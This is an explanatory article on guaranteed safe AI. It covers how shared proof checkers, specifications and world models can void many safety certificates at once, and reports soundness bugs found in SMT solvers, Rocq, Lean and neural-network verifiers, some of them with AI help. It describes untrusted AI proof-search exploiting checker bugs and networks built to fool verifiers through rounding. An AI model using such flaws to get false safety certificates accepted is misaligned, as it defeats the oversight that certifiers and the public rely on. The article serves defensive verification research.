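# When a shared proof checker, specification or world model is wrong: how one flaw can void many AI safety certificates

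## How many certificates come to depend on one component

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software or hardware behaves as its designers intended. Engineers write the intended behaviour in a formal language, construct a proof that the design conforms to it, and have a computer check each step. Some AI safety researchers want to extend this to advanced AI, so that a system would operate only if someone could supply a machine-checked proof that its effects stay within agreed limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several such proposals under the name guaranteed safe AI and gives them a common structure.

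If safety proofs become a common way to certify AI systems, certifiers will probably share proof-checking programs, definitions of harm and models of the surroundings across systems, because each is expensive to build and hard to get right. A mistake in a shared part undermines every safety proof that rests on it. Engineers call this common-mode failure, in which several systems or safeguards fail from one shared cause.

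### The three-part scheme

A guaranteed safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, depends on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case, this guarantee is a formal proof, stored as a proof certificate that anyone with the right software can recheck.

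An electricity grid is a convenient example. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists real-time power dispatch among the possible applications. One project in that programme is developing test problems and software for AI agents that coordinate devices on the grid (Power Systems Architecture Lab, *ARIA SAGEflex*).

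Suppose a neural network sets the output of the generators and batteries in one region every five minutes. Its world model contains equations for the flow of power through the lines, the speed at which generators respond, and the effect of losing a line. It represents wind with a probability distribution. For a large factory's demand, it may give only a range, from zero to the contracted maximum, and the proof must then hold for every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for human behaviour, which nobody can model both accurately and in a form people can understand.

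The specification might require that the grid's frequency have at most a one-in-a-million probability of leaving the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz in the next 24 hours. Dalrymple gives a more ambitious example, which caps the probability that a controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

Finding a proof for such a controller is very hard, and the plan is to leave the search to powerful AI systems that nobody needs to trust. Checking a finished proof is much easier. A comparatively simple program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects the certificate. If it accepts and works correctly, then with controller *C* in charge, the probability of violating the specification *S* is at most one in a million for every way of filling in the open quantities in the world model *M*.

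That is a strong statement about *M*, because it covers cases that no test would have reached. It is a weaker statement about the actual grid, since *M* may leave out something that matters. *S* may too: the frequency can stay inside its band while a transformer overheats. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification over *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 288 five-minute steps in a day and an ε of one in 100,000, that comes to about 99.7%. The remaining 0.3%, which allows for error in the model, is far larger than the one-in-a-million bound. The proof also doesn't establish that the network running in the control room is the one it describes.

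### Soundness and the trusted base

A proof checker is sound if it accepts only statements that follow from its axioms. A soundness bug makes it accept something false as proved. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs. Its small core, called the kernel, does the final checking, so soundness bugs in the kernel are the serious ones.

The worst case is a proof of False, meaning a proof of a contradiction that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts both *P* and not-*P*, it can be made to accept any statement *Q*, because "*P* or *Q*" follows from *P*, and combining that with not-*P* gives *Q*. *Q* could be "this controller keeps the grid stable", and the checker would accept it even for a controller that does not keep the grid stable. This does not make every proof the checker has accepted wrong, and most ordinary proofs may never touch the faulty code, but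 the checker's acceptance is no longer enough to establish that a proof is valid.

Verification researchers use the term trusted base for everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves safety properties of the software boundary around an AI model. Its stated trusted base consists of the policy that the boundary enforces, the definitions that tie the abstract model to the concrete program, the assumption that every external effect passes through the modelled interface, the verifier and compiler of the programming language Dafny, and a small piece of glue code that passes actions in at run time. The AI model, its training and its prompts are not in the trusted base, because the proof covers any action the model might choose.

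For the grid controller, the trusted base would include the checker, the compiler and hardware it relies on, the specification, the world model, and the link between the network in the proof and the network in use. It would not include the AI system that found the proof. Some parts of the base are specific to one installation, but every certified AI system in the world could use the same checker.

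### Accrediting a component, certifying a system

Accrediting a component means approving a checker, specification or world model for use in certification. Certifying a system means accepting a proof about that particular system that relies on accredited components. An operator cannot tell from a grid model's accreditation whether any given controller is safe. But if the authority withdraws that accreditation, every certificate that used the model loses its basis.

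The accrediting authority here is hypothetical, and so far there is no general legal duty to prove an AI system safe. The EU, California and New York laws covered in *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* require safety protocols and incident reports. Illinois requires yearly outside audits, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes in *Show Your Work* (2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main bills in the US Congress rely on evaluations and on powers to block dangerous models. ARIA's programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should pass through a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that checks proofs before the system may act. In May 2026 Ammann, the programme's new director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now focuses on verification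 tools that many fields can use, starting with cybersecurity.

### Why developers would share components

Sharing components saves money. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a thorough suite of safety tests costs roughly as much for each new AI system as for the last, which tempts developers to cut corners. Once specifications and verification methods exist, however, another system can be verified at a much lower marginal cost. In an invented example, a specification, a world model and a checker together cost £5 million to build and audit, and each proof costs another £50,000. Certifying 200 systems would then cost £1.01 billion with separate components for each system, but £15 million with shared components.

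Much of the fixed cost is expert labour. Dalrymple's thesis requires teams of people to audit a world model before it can serve as a "root of trust" for certification, and only a limited number of engineers can audit a model of a transmission network. Once audited, the model could serve every controller that operates on that network.

Sharing also has a political use. Dalrymple and colleagues expect proof certificates to help governments or companies that distrust one another, because each side can check the other's proofs against a public specification. This works only if both sides accept the same specification and trust the checking. A single public specification also gives regulators and citizens the same text to debate.

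ARIA has planned for shared components from the start. Dalrymple's thesis called for one proof language that could cover many existing kinds of certificate, with a checker that AI systems could use as they work. Under Ammann, the plan has grown into an open-source toolkit with a store of proved theorems, each guaranteed true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple presented the toolkit as a foundation for the next generation of AI. Ammann hopes that researchers, start-ups and AI companies will keep building on it after the programme ends in 2027. If they do, many proofs will depend on the same few programs.

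The Common Criteria certification system shows how far such concentration can go. Under this international standard, accredited laboratories evaluate the security of IT products and national bodies certify them. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) collected the documents of all 5,394 products certified by November 2023 and traced which products rely on which others, using a classifier that sorts about nine in ten references correctly. They found that 77 other certified products relied on one Infineon smartcard chip, directly or through intermediate products. That chip contained a cryptographic library with a serious flaw, known as ROCA. The ten most relied-upon components in November 2023, all similar chips, supported 23% of valid smartcard certificates, and about a dozen components supported more than 10% of the whole catalogue.

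Vendors had the incentive that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. A vendor who builds on a certified chip only has to show that the product uses the chip properly, and can skip evaluating the chip again. Concentration on this scale is not inevitable, but it appears where products consist of certified layers, one on top of another. About 62% of smartcards reused a certified component, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. Guaranteed safe AI would have the same layered structure as smartcards.

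### What sharing does to the risk

This calculation covers 200 certified AI systems and only one type of component, such as the checker. For illustration, it assumes that any given component has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that voids the certificates that depend on it.

If each of the 200 systems has its own checker, and each checker independently has a 0.01 chance of failing, the number of void certificates follows a binomial distribution with mean 200 × 0.01 = 2 and variance 200 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98. If all 200 systems share one checker, the number is either 0 or 200. The mean is still 2, but the variance is 200² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 396. A market with ten checkers, each serving twenty systems, falls between these extremes.

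| Arrangement | Expected void certificates | Variance | Chance that none is void | Chance that all 200 are void |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate checkers | 2 | 1.98 | 13.4% | practically zero |
| 10 checkers, 20 systems each | 2 | 39.6 | 90.4% | practically zero |
| 1 shared checker | 2 | 396 | 99% | 1% |

With separate checkers, a regulator should expect one or two void certificates most of the time, and the chance of more than ten is below one in 100,000. With a shared checker, there is a 99% chance that no certificates are void and a 1% chance that all of them are. A certificate also needs a specification and a world model. If the 200 systems share those too, and each component has an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance of losing every certificate rises to about 3%.

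Whether the higher variance matters depends on how the harm grows with the number of void certificates. If 200 void certificates are exactly 200 times as bad as one, the arrangements are equally good and the cheapest is best. That seems wrong for grid controllers, because an operator who loses one controller can rely on neighbouring regions, but not if their controllers lost their certificates on the same day. However, a shared flaw needs only one repair, and a component that everybody uses will attract more scrutiny than any of 200 separate ones. In the Common Criteria data, more widely used products did tend to have higher assurance levels, though the correlation was weak (0.23). Scrutiny would have to cut the shared checker's chance of a flaw from 1% to about one in 20,000 to bring the variance down to that of 200 separate checkers. A tenfold improvement would still cut the expected number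 of void certificates from 2 to 0.2, and many regulators might accept a 0.1% chance of losing them all in return.

### Void certificates, unsafe systems and accidents

The calculation gives the number of void certificates. Estimating how many systems are unsafe also requires the probability that a system with a void certificate is unsafe, and estimating accidents requires the probability that an unsafe system causes one.

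A certificate is void when it no longer counts as evidence. If someone finds a soundness bug in the shared checker, all 200 certificates become void that day, even though the controllers have not changed and every proof might still pass a repaired checker unaltered. A system is unsafe when its behaviour breaches the limits that the certificate was supposed to guarantee. A flawed checker makes it possible for a certified system to be unsafe, but the system may still be safe. An accident also requires other conditions, such as a storm that pushes an unsafe controller into a situation it handles badly when no backup takes over.

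A flaw can undermine many certificates while leaving few systems unsafe and causing few accidents. Suppose the bug hid a real fault in 5% of the 200 controllers, making 10 of them unsafe. If each of those has a 2% chance of causing an accident before its operator corrects it, the expected number of accidents is 0.2. The Common Criteria data also show that a reference to a product doesn't always mean dependence on it. Janovsky and colleagues read 245 references to widely used products by hand and found that 69% involved a product actually built into another one. Even then, a flaw may not spread, because the dependent product may never use the faulty function.

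Conversely, a controller can be unsafe while its certificate remains valid, if the specification omits the relevant danger. A system that meets its specification can also have an accident, because the specification may allow a small probability of one, such as one in a million.

A void certificate does harm even when every system it covers is safe. Under a rule of "no proof, no operation", the operators of 200 grid controllers would have to switch them off unless the authority let them run without valid evidence, and either option would be bad for a power grid.

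### Four views of the danger

One view is that effort should go into keeping a single trusted checker very small. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, which is short enough for many experts to read in full. The case for this view depends on how often soundness bugs turn up in small, heavily inspected kernels.

A more cautious approach would be to require several checkers, written by different teams, to accept every certificate. If a bug makes one checker accept a false proof, it does no damage unless the others accept that proof too. How much this protects against errors depends on whether the checkers fail independently or the teams tend to make the same mistakes.

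Others would worry about specifications and world models before checkers. Ammann leans this way, arguing that as proof search scales up, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit themselves. The relevant evidence is whether past failures of formally verified systems came from the checking or from the statements being checked.

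The last view is that some accredited component will turn out to be flawed, so there should be a plan to withdraw it. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors that watch a running system for signs that its world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup to take over, since nobody can simply disable the controller of a moving car. For a component that 200 systems share, the plan's success depends on how quickly an authority can find and replace the affected certificates, and on whether the systems can run safely in the meantime.

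## How often soundness bugs are found in solvers and proof checkers

Most of the evidence on how often solvers and proof checkers are wrong concerns satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. An SMT solver takes a formula about numbers, strings or other data and decides whether any values make it true. If some do, the formula is satisfiable, and the solver can usually supply such values, which logicians call a model.

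Many verification tools pass their hardest problems to such a solver. One is Dafny, whose verifier is in the trusted base of *Containment Verification*. To prove that a controller keeps the grid's frequency within its band, such a tool uses the solver to search for a case in which the frequency leaves the band. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no such case exists, so the tool reports the property as proved.

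Researchers count both wrong "unsatisfiable" and wrong "satisfiable" answers from a solver as soundness bugs, so their totals overstate the number of bugs that could produce a false certificate. A wrong "unsatisfiable" amounts to a proof of something false, whereas a wrong "satisfiable" makes the tool reject a property that holds. Anyone can expose the second error by putting the values the solver supplies into the formula.

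### Testing a solver when nobody knows the right answer

Testers look for these bugs mainly by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour. Wrong answers are harder to spot than crashes, because the tester usually has no independent way to find out whether a randomly generated formula is satisfiable.

Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, solved this by building formulas whose answer they knew in advance. They start with two formulas that are easy to satisfy:

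- *x* > 0 and *x* > 1
- *y* < 0 and *y* < 1

The values *x* = 2 and *y* = −1 satisfy them. Now introduce a new variable *z*, intended to equal *x* + *y*. If *z* = *x* + *y*, then *x* = *z* − *y* and *y* = *z* − *x*, so some occurrences of *x* and *y* can give way to those expressions. Joining the two formulas then produces:

- *x* > 0 and *z* − *y* > 1 and *z* − *x* < 0 and *y* < 1

This formula must be satisfiable, because setting *x* = 2, *y* = −1 and *z* = 1 turns its four conditions into 2 > 0, 2 > 1, −1 < 0 and −1 < 1. The same argument works for any two satisfiable formulas with no variables in common, however long they are. If the original variables keep their values from a solution of each formula and *z* is the sum of the two chosen variables, every new expression has the same value as the variable it replaced, so both halves stay true. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", it has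 a soundness bug.

When fusing two unsatisfiable formulas, Winterer and colleagues also add the equation *z* = *x* + *y* to keep the result unsatisfiable. For example, "*x* > 0 and *x* < 0" and "*y* ≠ *y*" are both unsatisfiable. Without the added equation, replacing one *x* and one *y* as before gives "*x* > 0 and *z* − *y* < 0 and *z* − *x* ≠ *y*", which *x* = 1, *y* = 1, *z* = 0 satisfies.

The fused formula is logically no harder than the two original formulas, but it can make the solver run very different code. If *z* is the product of *x* and *y*, for example, the replacements involve division by a variable, and simple linear arithmetic becomes nonlinear. In one case both original formulas had the obvious solution −1, but the solver CVC4 returned "unsatisfiable" for their fusion, which is the dangerous kind of error. A recent code change had introduced the bug, and the developers quickly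 fixed it.

The alternative is to run two solvers on the same formula and look for disagreement. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) does this with Z3 and cvc5, the successor of CVC4. When one solver returns "satisfiable" and the other "unsatisfiable", the program substitutes the values from the first solver's model into the formula. If this makes the formula true, the solver that returned "unsatisfiable" is wrong. If it doesn't, the model is invalid.

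Comparing two solvers works on any formula both can read, so it can test a far wider variety of formulas than semantic fusion. However, it cannot detect a mistake that both solvers make, or test features that only one solver supports. For those features, Sun and colleagues compare different versions of the same solver, which misses any bug that all the versions contain. Semantic fusion needs only one solver and avoids both problems, but it can test only formulas built from others with known answers.

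### Seven years of fuzzing Z3 and cvc5

Winterer (2024) recalls in *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* that by early 2019, Z3 and CVC4 had been in development for more than a decade and had shown very few soundness bugs. Winterer and colleagues then ran YinYang, their semantic-fusion tool, for four months. Developers confirmed 45 of the bugs it found, including 29 soundness bugs (24 in Z3 and 5 in CVC4). YinYang accounted for more than two thirds of all soundness bugs recorded in Z3's nonlinear arithmetic since 2015, so the earlier record mostly reflected how few people had looked for such bugs.

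Further testing kept finding bugs. Winterer's thesis reports 1,825 bugs in the two solvers, found with five testing methods between July 2019 and July 2024. Of these, 483 were soundness bugs (395 in Z3 and 88 in CVC4 or cvc5), an average of about eight a month. Developers had fixed 349 of them. The most productive method, also one of the simplest, found 1,254 bugs, including 312 soundness bugs. It replaces an operator in an existing formula with another of the same type, such as "less than" with "at most", and compares the solvers' answers.

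Of the 483 bugs, 286 occurred in the solvers' default modes. The rest needed non-default settings, so they would not affect an ordinary user. A certification authority could exclude these by requiring the default settings, but 286 is still a large number for software that people had thought mature.

There is some evidence that solvers are improving. One of Winterer's methods tests formulas systematically from the smallest upwards, so successive releases can be given the same tests. In these tests, recent versions of both solvers were more correct than older ones. Soundness bugs have also fallen as a share of reported bugs, from 64% in the YinYang campaign to 26% over the five years and 9% in *Once4All*. In that last paper, Sun and colleagues reported 45 bugs, of which developers confirmed 43. Of the 45, 35 were crashes, 6 were invalid models and only 4 were soundness bugs. Crashes are less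 serious here because a solver that crashes doesn't certify anything.

I would not conclude much from the falling share, because the methods test different things. YinYang tested long-established arithmetic and string features with formulas designed to reveal wrong answers. *Once4All* uses a language model to read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate pieces of formulas, which lets it test recently added features.

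Eleven of its bugs involved new or solver-specific features, and most affected only the development versions. However, three of the Z3 bugs had gone undetected for more than six years, through all the earlier campaigns. In 24-hour runs, none of the fuzzers that Sun and colleagues compared executed half the lines of code in either solver.

The latest fuzzing campaign still found new bugs in Z3 and cvc5, after seven years of fuzzing by others. Maltsis and Winterer (2026) built Typos, a fuzzer that uses a language model only at the start, to label the parts of existing programs with their types. It then mutates the programs by swapping parts of the same type. Labelling nearly 55,000 files in 21 languages cost about $215. In six months Typos found 107 confirmed new bugs in compilers, databases and other software, including 37 in the two SMT solvers (18 in Z3 and 19 in cvc5).

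Maltsis and Winterer show one of the Z3 soundness bugs in full. The formula, which no engineer would write, requires two integers whose product is 6.95232 and obscures this with several uses of the cosine of zero. No such integers exist, but Z3 returned "satisfiable" with an invalid model. This is the less dangerous kind of error, and substituting the model's values into the formula exposes it.

### Rocq's list of critical bugs

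Unlike a solver, the kernel of a proof assistant doesn't have to search for anything, so one would expect it to have fewer bugs. The best long-run record supports this, and comes from Rocq, a widely used proof assistant called Coq until 2025.

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs found since version 8.0 (2004). Entries typically give the faulty component, the affected versions, the finder, any known exploit and the risk that a user would trigger the bug by accident. Debian's *critical-bugs.md*, the copy that accompanied version 8.20.0 in 2024, lists 49 fixed bugs and 6 unfixed ones, or between two and three a year. Not all of them yield a proof of False. Some concern the commands that report what a proof relies on, and a few are clashes between axioms that users might want to combine.

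Nineteen of the 49 fixed bugs were in what the list calls conversion machines, the code that computes whether two expressions have the same value. Rocq has a basic version of this code and two faster ones that compile the expressions first. From version 8.1 until 2015, one of the fast versions could confuse two members of a type with more than 256 constructors, the basic forms its values can take. The other once translated the Greek letter α and the text "\_\_U03b1\_" into the same name, which was enough to make True and False identical. Much of the risk therefore came from making the kernel fast, and a certification authority that can accept slower checking could leave the fast versions out.

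The developers rate many of the bugs as unlikely to occur by chance, but there are exceptions. On 32-bit computers, versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 gave the wrong result for every calculation with one library of large numbers. Another flaw, with a moderate risk of accidental use, lasted from May 2006 until August 2019.

### AI-assisted searches in 2026

Most entries on Rocq's list credit one of its own developers, so the rate of discovery depended on how much time a few experts had. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to search for proofs of False with hints from experts. It found seven in Rocq, about as many bugs as the list had gained in two and a half average years, and none in the official kernel of Lean, another leading proof assistant. These results reflect what the experts and the model could do together, and the hints may have suited one system better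 than the other.

Security databases now list such bugs as vulnerabilities. Two that VulnCheck, a vulnerability-intelligence company, lists under Stérin's name are in Rocq's guard checker, which makes sure that every recursive function eventually stops. If Rocq accepted a function defined by *f*(*n*) = *f*(*n*) + 1, which never stops, a user could subtract *f*(*n*) from both sides and conclude that 0 = 1. VulnCheck says one of the bugs allowed nearly the same thing, a value equal to its own successor. That bug entered in version 8.20 and remained until 9.2.0. The other, according to VulnCheck, let a function pass itself to a second function without the guard checker tracking it, which produced a statement equivalent to its own negation, like "this sentence is false".

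Rocq's Print Assumptions command lists the axioms behind a proof. It lists nothing unusual for either bug, so an auditor who relied on it would have accepted the false proof. Version 9.2.0 fixed these two bugs but not a third one in the guard checker, which Yann Leray and Jonathan Brossard found. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes the third bug.

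Another bug switched off the checks on universes, the levels into which Rocq sorts its types to prevent paradoxes about types that contain themselves. No fix was available when the vulnerability database OSV published *CVE-2026-72714* in August 2026. Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records that the Linux distribution Fedora closed its ticket six weeks later, on 6 October, with packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

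A soundness bug also turned up in Lean's kernel after its clean result. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and version 4.32.1, released on 22 July 2026, fixed it (Lean, 2026). Lean files can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file. A malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to get a proof of False accepted. Lean's developers point out that such a program already had cruder ways to do this. For proofs that may have been written dishonestly, they recommend a separate tool called comparator, which the bug did not affect.

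More fixes followed within three weeks. The release notes for version 4.33.0, published on 10 August (Lean 2026), list twelve changes under kernel soundness and robustness. Five of them fixed soundness bugs, including Hulin's, and another fixed a possible one. Two of the five, including bug 14576, did affect people who used comparator without also running an external checker. More people were probably searching for bugs, with better models, since the kernel is unlikely to have become so much worse between March and August.

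Another Lean bug shows why it matters which features a proof uses. The security firm Trail of Bits found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. It was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean has both a logical definition of the function, which it uses in ordinary proofs, and compiled code, which runs faster. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. A user could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and derive Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines.

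The false proof exploits a bug outside Lean's kernel. It uses native_decide, which takes the compiled program's answer as an extra axiom and so adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean's command for listing axioms shows the extra axiom, so a certification authority could have blocked this proof by banning extra axioms. Such a ban would not have stopped the Rocq proofs. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for its memory-safety part about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

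### Neural-network verifiers

A certificate for the grid controller also has to cover the neural network that sets the generators' output. Programs called neural-network verifiers take a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and try to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range. Many calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits for each layer in turn, and split the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. Most do not produce a proof that a small checker could examine, so the verifier itself is part of the trusted base.

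Neural network verifiers are hard to test because nobody knows the right answers to hard problems. At the 2023 verification competition, a team using the verifier Marabou reported success on every problem in one set. No rival could find a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this episode in *SoundnessBench*, and they responded by building networks with known faults.

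They choose an input near the edge of the permitted range and train the network to misclassify it by a tiny margin. They also train it to classify other inputs correctly, so that the usual search methods don't find the fault. They then attack the trained network with much stronger searches and discard every planted counterexample those searches find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, and a verifier that reports any of those cases as verified is wrong.

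Three well-known neural network verifiers made false claims when tested on 26 networks, though on most of the networks no verifier did. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29 of the 30 cases on three networks, and the cause is still unknown. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, and a competitor, NeuralSAT, each wrongly verified all ten cases on two other networks in one of their modes.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed because of the same flaw in auto_LiRPA, a software library that both use to calculate bounds. The library treated two settings of an averaging layer as always equal, so when they differed, it returned wrong bounds without warning. This was a small common-mode failure between verifiers from different teams, and one repair to the library fixed both.

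*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) adopted the idea by including a set of problems that all have counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the errors of thirteen verifiers on the main set of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and gave one incorrect result. NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and gave 94 incorrect results. Agate, an unfinished tool by a single developer, gave 254 correct results and 955 incorrect ones. Five tools gave no incorrect results, including the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers describe as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language.

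These figures are only a rough guide to how often tools issue false certificates. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. If it can't supply a valid one, it is at fault, but wrongly reporting a violation would never lead to a false certificate. If a tool wrongly verifies a property and no competitor finds a counterexample, the organisers have no way to notice, and the tool scores full points. Ladner and colleagues list requiring a proof with every "verified" result as a longer-term goal. Users would then have to trust a smaller checker instead of a large verifier.

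Even a checked proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to produce counterexamples to the results of two verifiers.

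Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can correctly bound what a network would compute with exact arithmetic and still be wrong about what the deployed network computes with rounding, on hardware that may change the order of operations between runs. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that guarantees about the deployed network need far more computation.

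Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network with such a detector, so the result matters most when the network's supplier has a reason to deceive the certifier. Rounding is a smaller problem for networks from honest suppliers, and a certifier can reduce it by requiring a safety margin and specifying the hardware and software the network must run on.

### Accidental and deliberate triggers

*Once4All* generated about ten million formulas, and 727 of them (about one in 14,000) triggered solver bugs, mostly crashes. The formulas came from material that had already exposed bugs, so the rate for ordinary engineering problems is probably much lower. If people write proofs in good faith, a soundness bug in the checker will probably leave nearly all their results intact.

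Under guaranteed safe AI, the proofs would come from untrusted AI systems, whose search for proofs can expose checker bugs as a fuzzer does, even if the systems don't intend to deceive. Suppose a bug makes the checker accept one in a million attempted proofs of a certain false statement. Engineers who submit a hundred attempts have a 0.01% chance of hitting the bug. An AI system that submits ten million should expect to hit it about ten times, and the checker will accept only those attempts. Something close to this has already happened. Lean's post-mortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces that bug to a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, which someone had produced with AI assistance.

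Given these bug counts, the 1% chance of a flaw used in the earlier calculation for 200 grid controllers is much too low if it means the chance that a checker contains any soundness bug. Every Rocq release from 8.1 to 8.20 contained at least one bug on the critical list. If an authority voided all certificates whenever anyone found a soundness bug in the shared kernel, the operators could have lost theirs two or three times a year with Rocq, and twice in three weeks with Lean in the summer of 2026. If it voided only the certificates whose proofs failed on the repaired kernel, then after most of those bugs the operators might only have had to run the check again.

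## The case for requiring several independent checkers

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, expects more kernel bugs. In March 2026 he argued that AI systems will find the bugs in proof checkers, so the architecture around the checkers has to withstand them. He wants several separately written programs to check every important proof, so that a false proof would have to pass all of them. After Lean's July bugs, he repeated the warning in a comment that Openwall (2026), a computer-security project, quotes: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

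This argument does not assume that any particular kernel is correct, but it is compatible with efforts to improve kernels. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), which applies mathematical logic to AI safety proofs, lists three remedies: re-checking with an independent verifier, proving the kernel correct, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect. An authority could use all three.

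### Separate checkers for Lean

Lean can export a proof as a text file that spells out every definition and step. Any program that implements Lean's rules can read the file and check the proof. The main checker besides the official kernel is Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) explains why Lean needed new external checkers. Lean 3 had several, and nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote most of the system and extended the kernel to make it faster, for instance by adding special support for arithmetic on very large numbers. The extensions introduced some soundness bugs, and the old external checkers no longer worked. Carneiro concludes that good intentions are not enough, and that testing helps less with soundness bugs than with common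 ones, because soundness bugs tend to lie in cases the developer never considered. Someone else writing a second checker might consider those cases.

An arithmetic bug from 2022 made Lean's official kernel accept a false proof, which the independent checker Nanoda rejected. A similar risk came to light in August 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), some official releases had used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, with bugs that could make Lean accept false results in rare cases. Reading the kernel's own code would not have revealed those bugs, but a checker that does its arithmetic without GMP would have caught the false results.

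Lean's creator reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in the official kernel in July, and that Nanoda caught all of them. The online version of the comparator tool now runs Nanoda by default.

Not everyone who accepts AI-written proofs requires several independent checkers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of whether AI models can solve open mathematical problems, accepts a proof only if comparator confirms that it proves exactly the statement that was set, uses only permitted axioms and passes a from-scratch check by the Lean kernel. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on a single kernel.

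### How the Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers

Requiring several checkers helps only if each of them works well. Since January 2026, Lean developer Joachim Breitner has run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison that tests every checker on the same exported proofs. In late November 2026 it used 150 valid proofs, which a checker must accept, 97 invalid ones, which it must reject, and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. The valid proofs range from one-line definitions to the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which takes up 5.9 gigabytes.

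The invalid proofs target particular mistakes. One mistake involves the rules for computing with functions defined case by case, such as a function with one value for zero and another for every successor. The exported file contains these rules, but a checker should also derive them itself and compare the two versions. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* explains that a checker may mistakenly compare the file's rules with themselves, so that any rule passes. The test supplies a wrong rule for the natural numbers and uses it to derive a proof of False.

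The arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed. A checker may decline a proof that uses features it doesn't support, and the arena treats crashes and timeouts as declines. This ranking suits certification, where accepting an invalid proof is worse than rejecting a valid one.

Nine of the 36 entries in November accepted at least one invalid proof. Eleven correctly judged all 247 valid and invalid proofs, though some of the eleven are versions of the same program. A perfect score shows that a checker avoids known mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence that the checker avoids mistakes nobody has yet tested for.

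The arena also helps developers learn from bugs in other checkers. After the July bug, Lean's developers added tests based on it, so developers of other checkers can find out whether theirs make the same mistake. Breitner (2026) reported in February, in the discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena*, that writing the tests had already exposed problems in both lean4lean and Nanoda.

### Acceptance rules

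An authority with several checkers needs a rule for combining their answers, such as requiring all of them to accept a proof or only a majority. Suppose, for illustration, that each checker has a 1% chance of accepting a given false proof and a 2% chance of rejecting a given valid one, and that the checkers err independently.

| Rule | False proof accepted | Valid proof rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 1% | 2% |
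| Both of two | 0.01% | 4.0% |
| All of three | 0.0001% | 5.9% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |

If each of three independent checkers accepts a false proof with probability 0.01 and rejects a valid one with probability 0.02, requiring all three to accept lets a false proof through with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. But it also rejects a valid proof with probability 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. A majority rule makes both errors less likely than they are with one checker. It also saves some work, because the third checker only has to run when the first two disagree.

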